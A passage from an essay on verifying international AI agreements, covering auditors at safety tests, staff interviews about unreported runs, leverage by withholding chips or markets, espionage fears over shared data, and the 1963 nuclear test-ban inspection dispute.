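Witnesses would be more reliable for the most important tests. MIRI's first draft would place the agency's auditors inside selected high-risk organisations to check a ban on certain research, and the same auditors could watch safety tests. They could confirm that the right version of the model answered the questions and that nobody stopped the run halfway, but they couldn't rule out an earlier rehearsal elsewhere.

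The best source on a run missing from a developer's log is probably someone who was there. Wasil and colleagues suggest regular in-person interviews with employees, because a determined government might stop its staff from contacting inspectors. They also propose inspections of AI developers, covering documents and possibly code. A tester who knows that a run is missing may never volunteer this, but may hesitate to lie about it in an interview. However, inspectors might never get to interview staff at a classified military laboratory.

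### Powerful states and secrets

No treaty body can make the United States or China accept a ruling. Much of the work on verification sets this problem aside. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for instance, assumes that key decision-makers are committed to cooperating. Daley is more doubtful. A country that expects a lasting advantage from its lead in AI has little reason to warn rivals of its progress, and the wording of a treaty cannot change that.

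Drafters can make an agreement depend less on obedience. If a state doesn't report a test, the other parties can withhold something they control, such as their own results, chips or access to their markets. They need neither that state's consent nor a court order against it. This works best between countries that each have something the other wants. Withholding will also harm the country that does it, so a government may overlook an unreported test when the trade is valuable enough.

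The objection about secrets is harder to answer, because better checking can make the problem worse. Daley describes a loop in which a state limits what it shares for fear of espionage, its rival becomes less certain and demands more access, and the first state grows more afraid. AI speeds this up because it can draw conclusions from data that looked harmless when a state handed it over. Even a series of pass-or-fail results could show a rival how often a laboratory produces new models and when it is about to release one.

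Some precautions take little effort. States could report on fixed dates, which would hide the pace of their work, and publish only whether a score crossed the threshold. The treaty body could delete data it no longer needed and let each state check what the body had kept and passed on. Daley calls for safeguards of this kind but expects some leakage under any design. With fixed dates, however, a dangerous model could be in use for months before its result was due.

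Governments would still have to decide how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to police a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a seismologist. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors.
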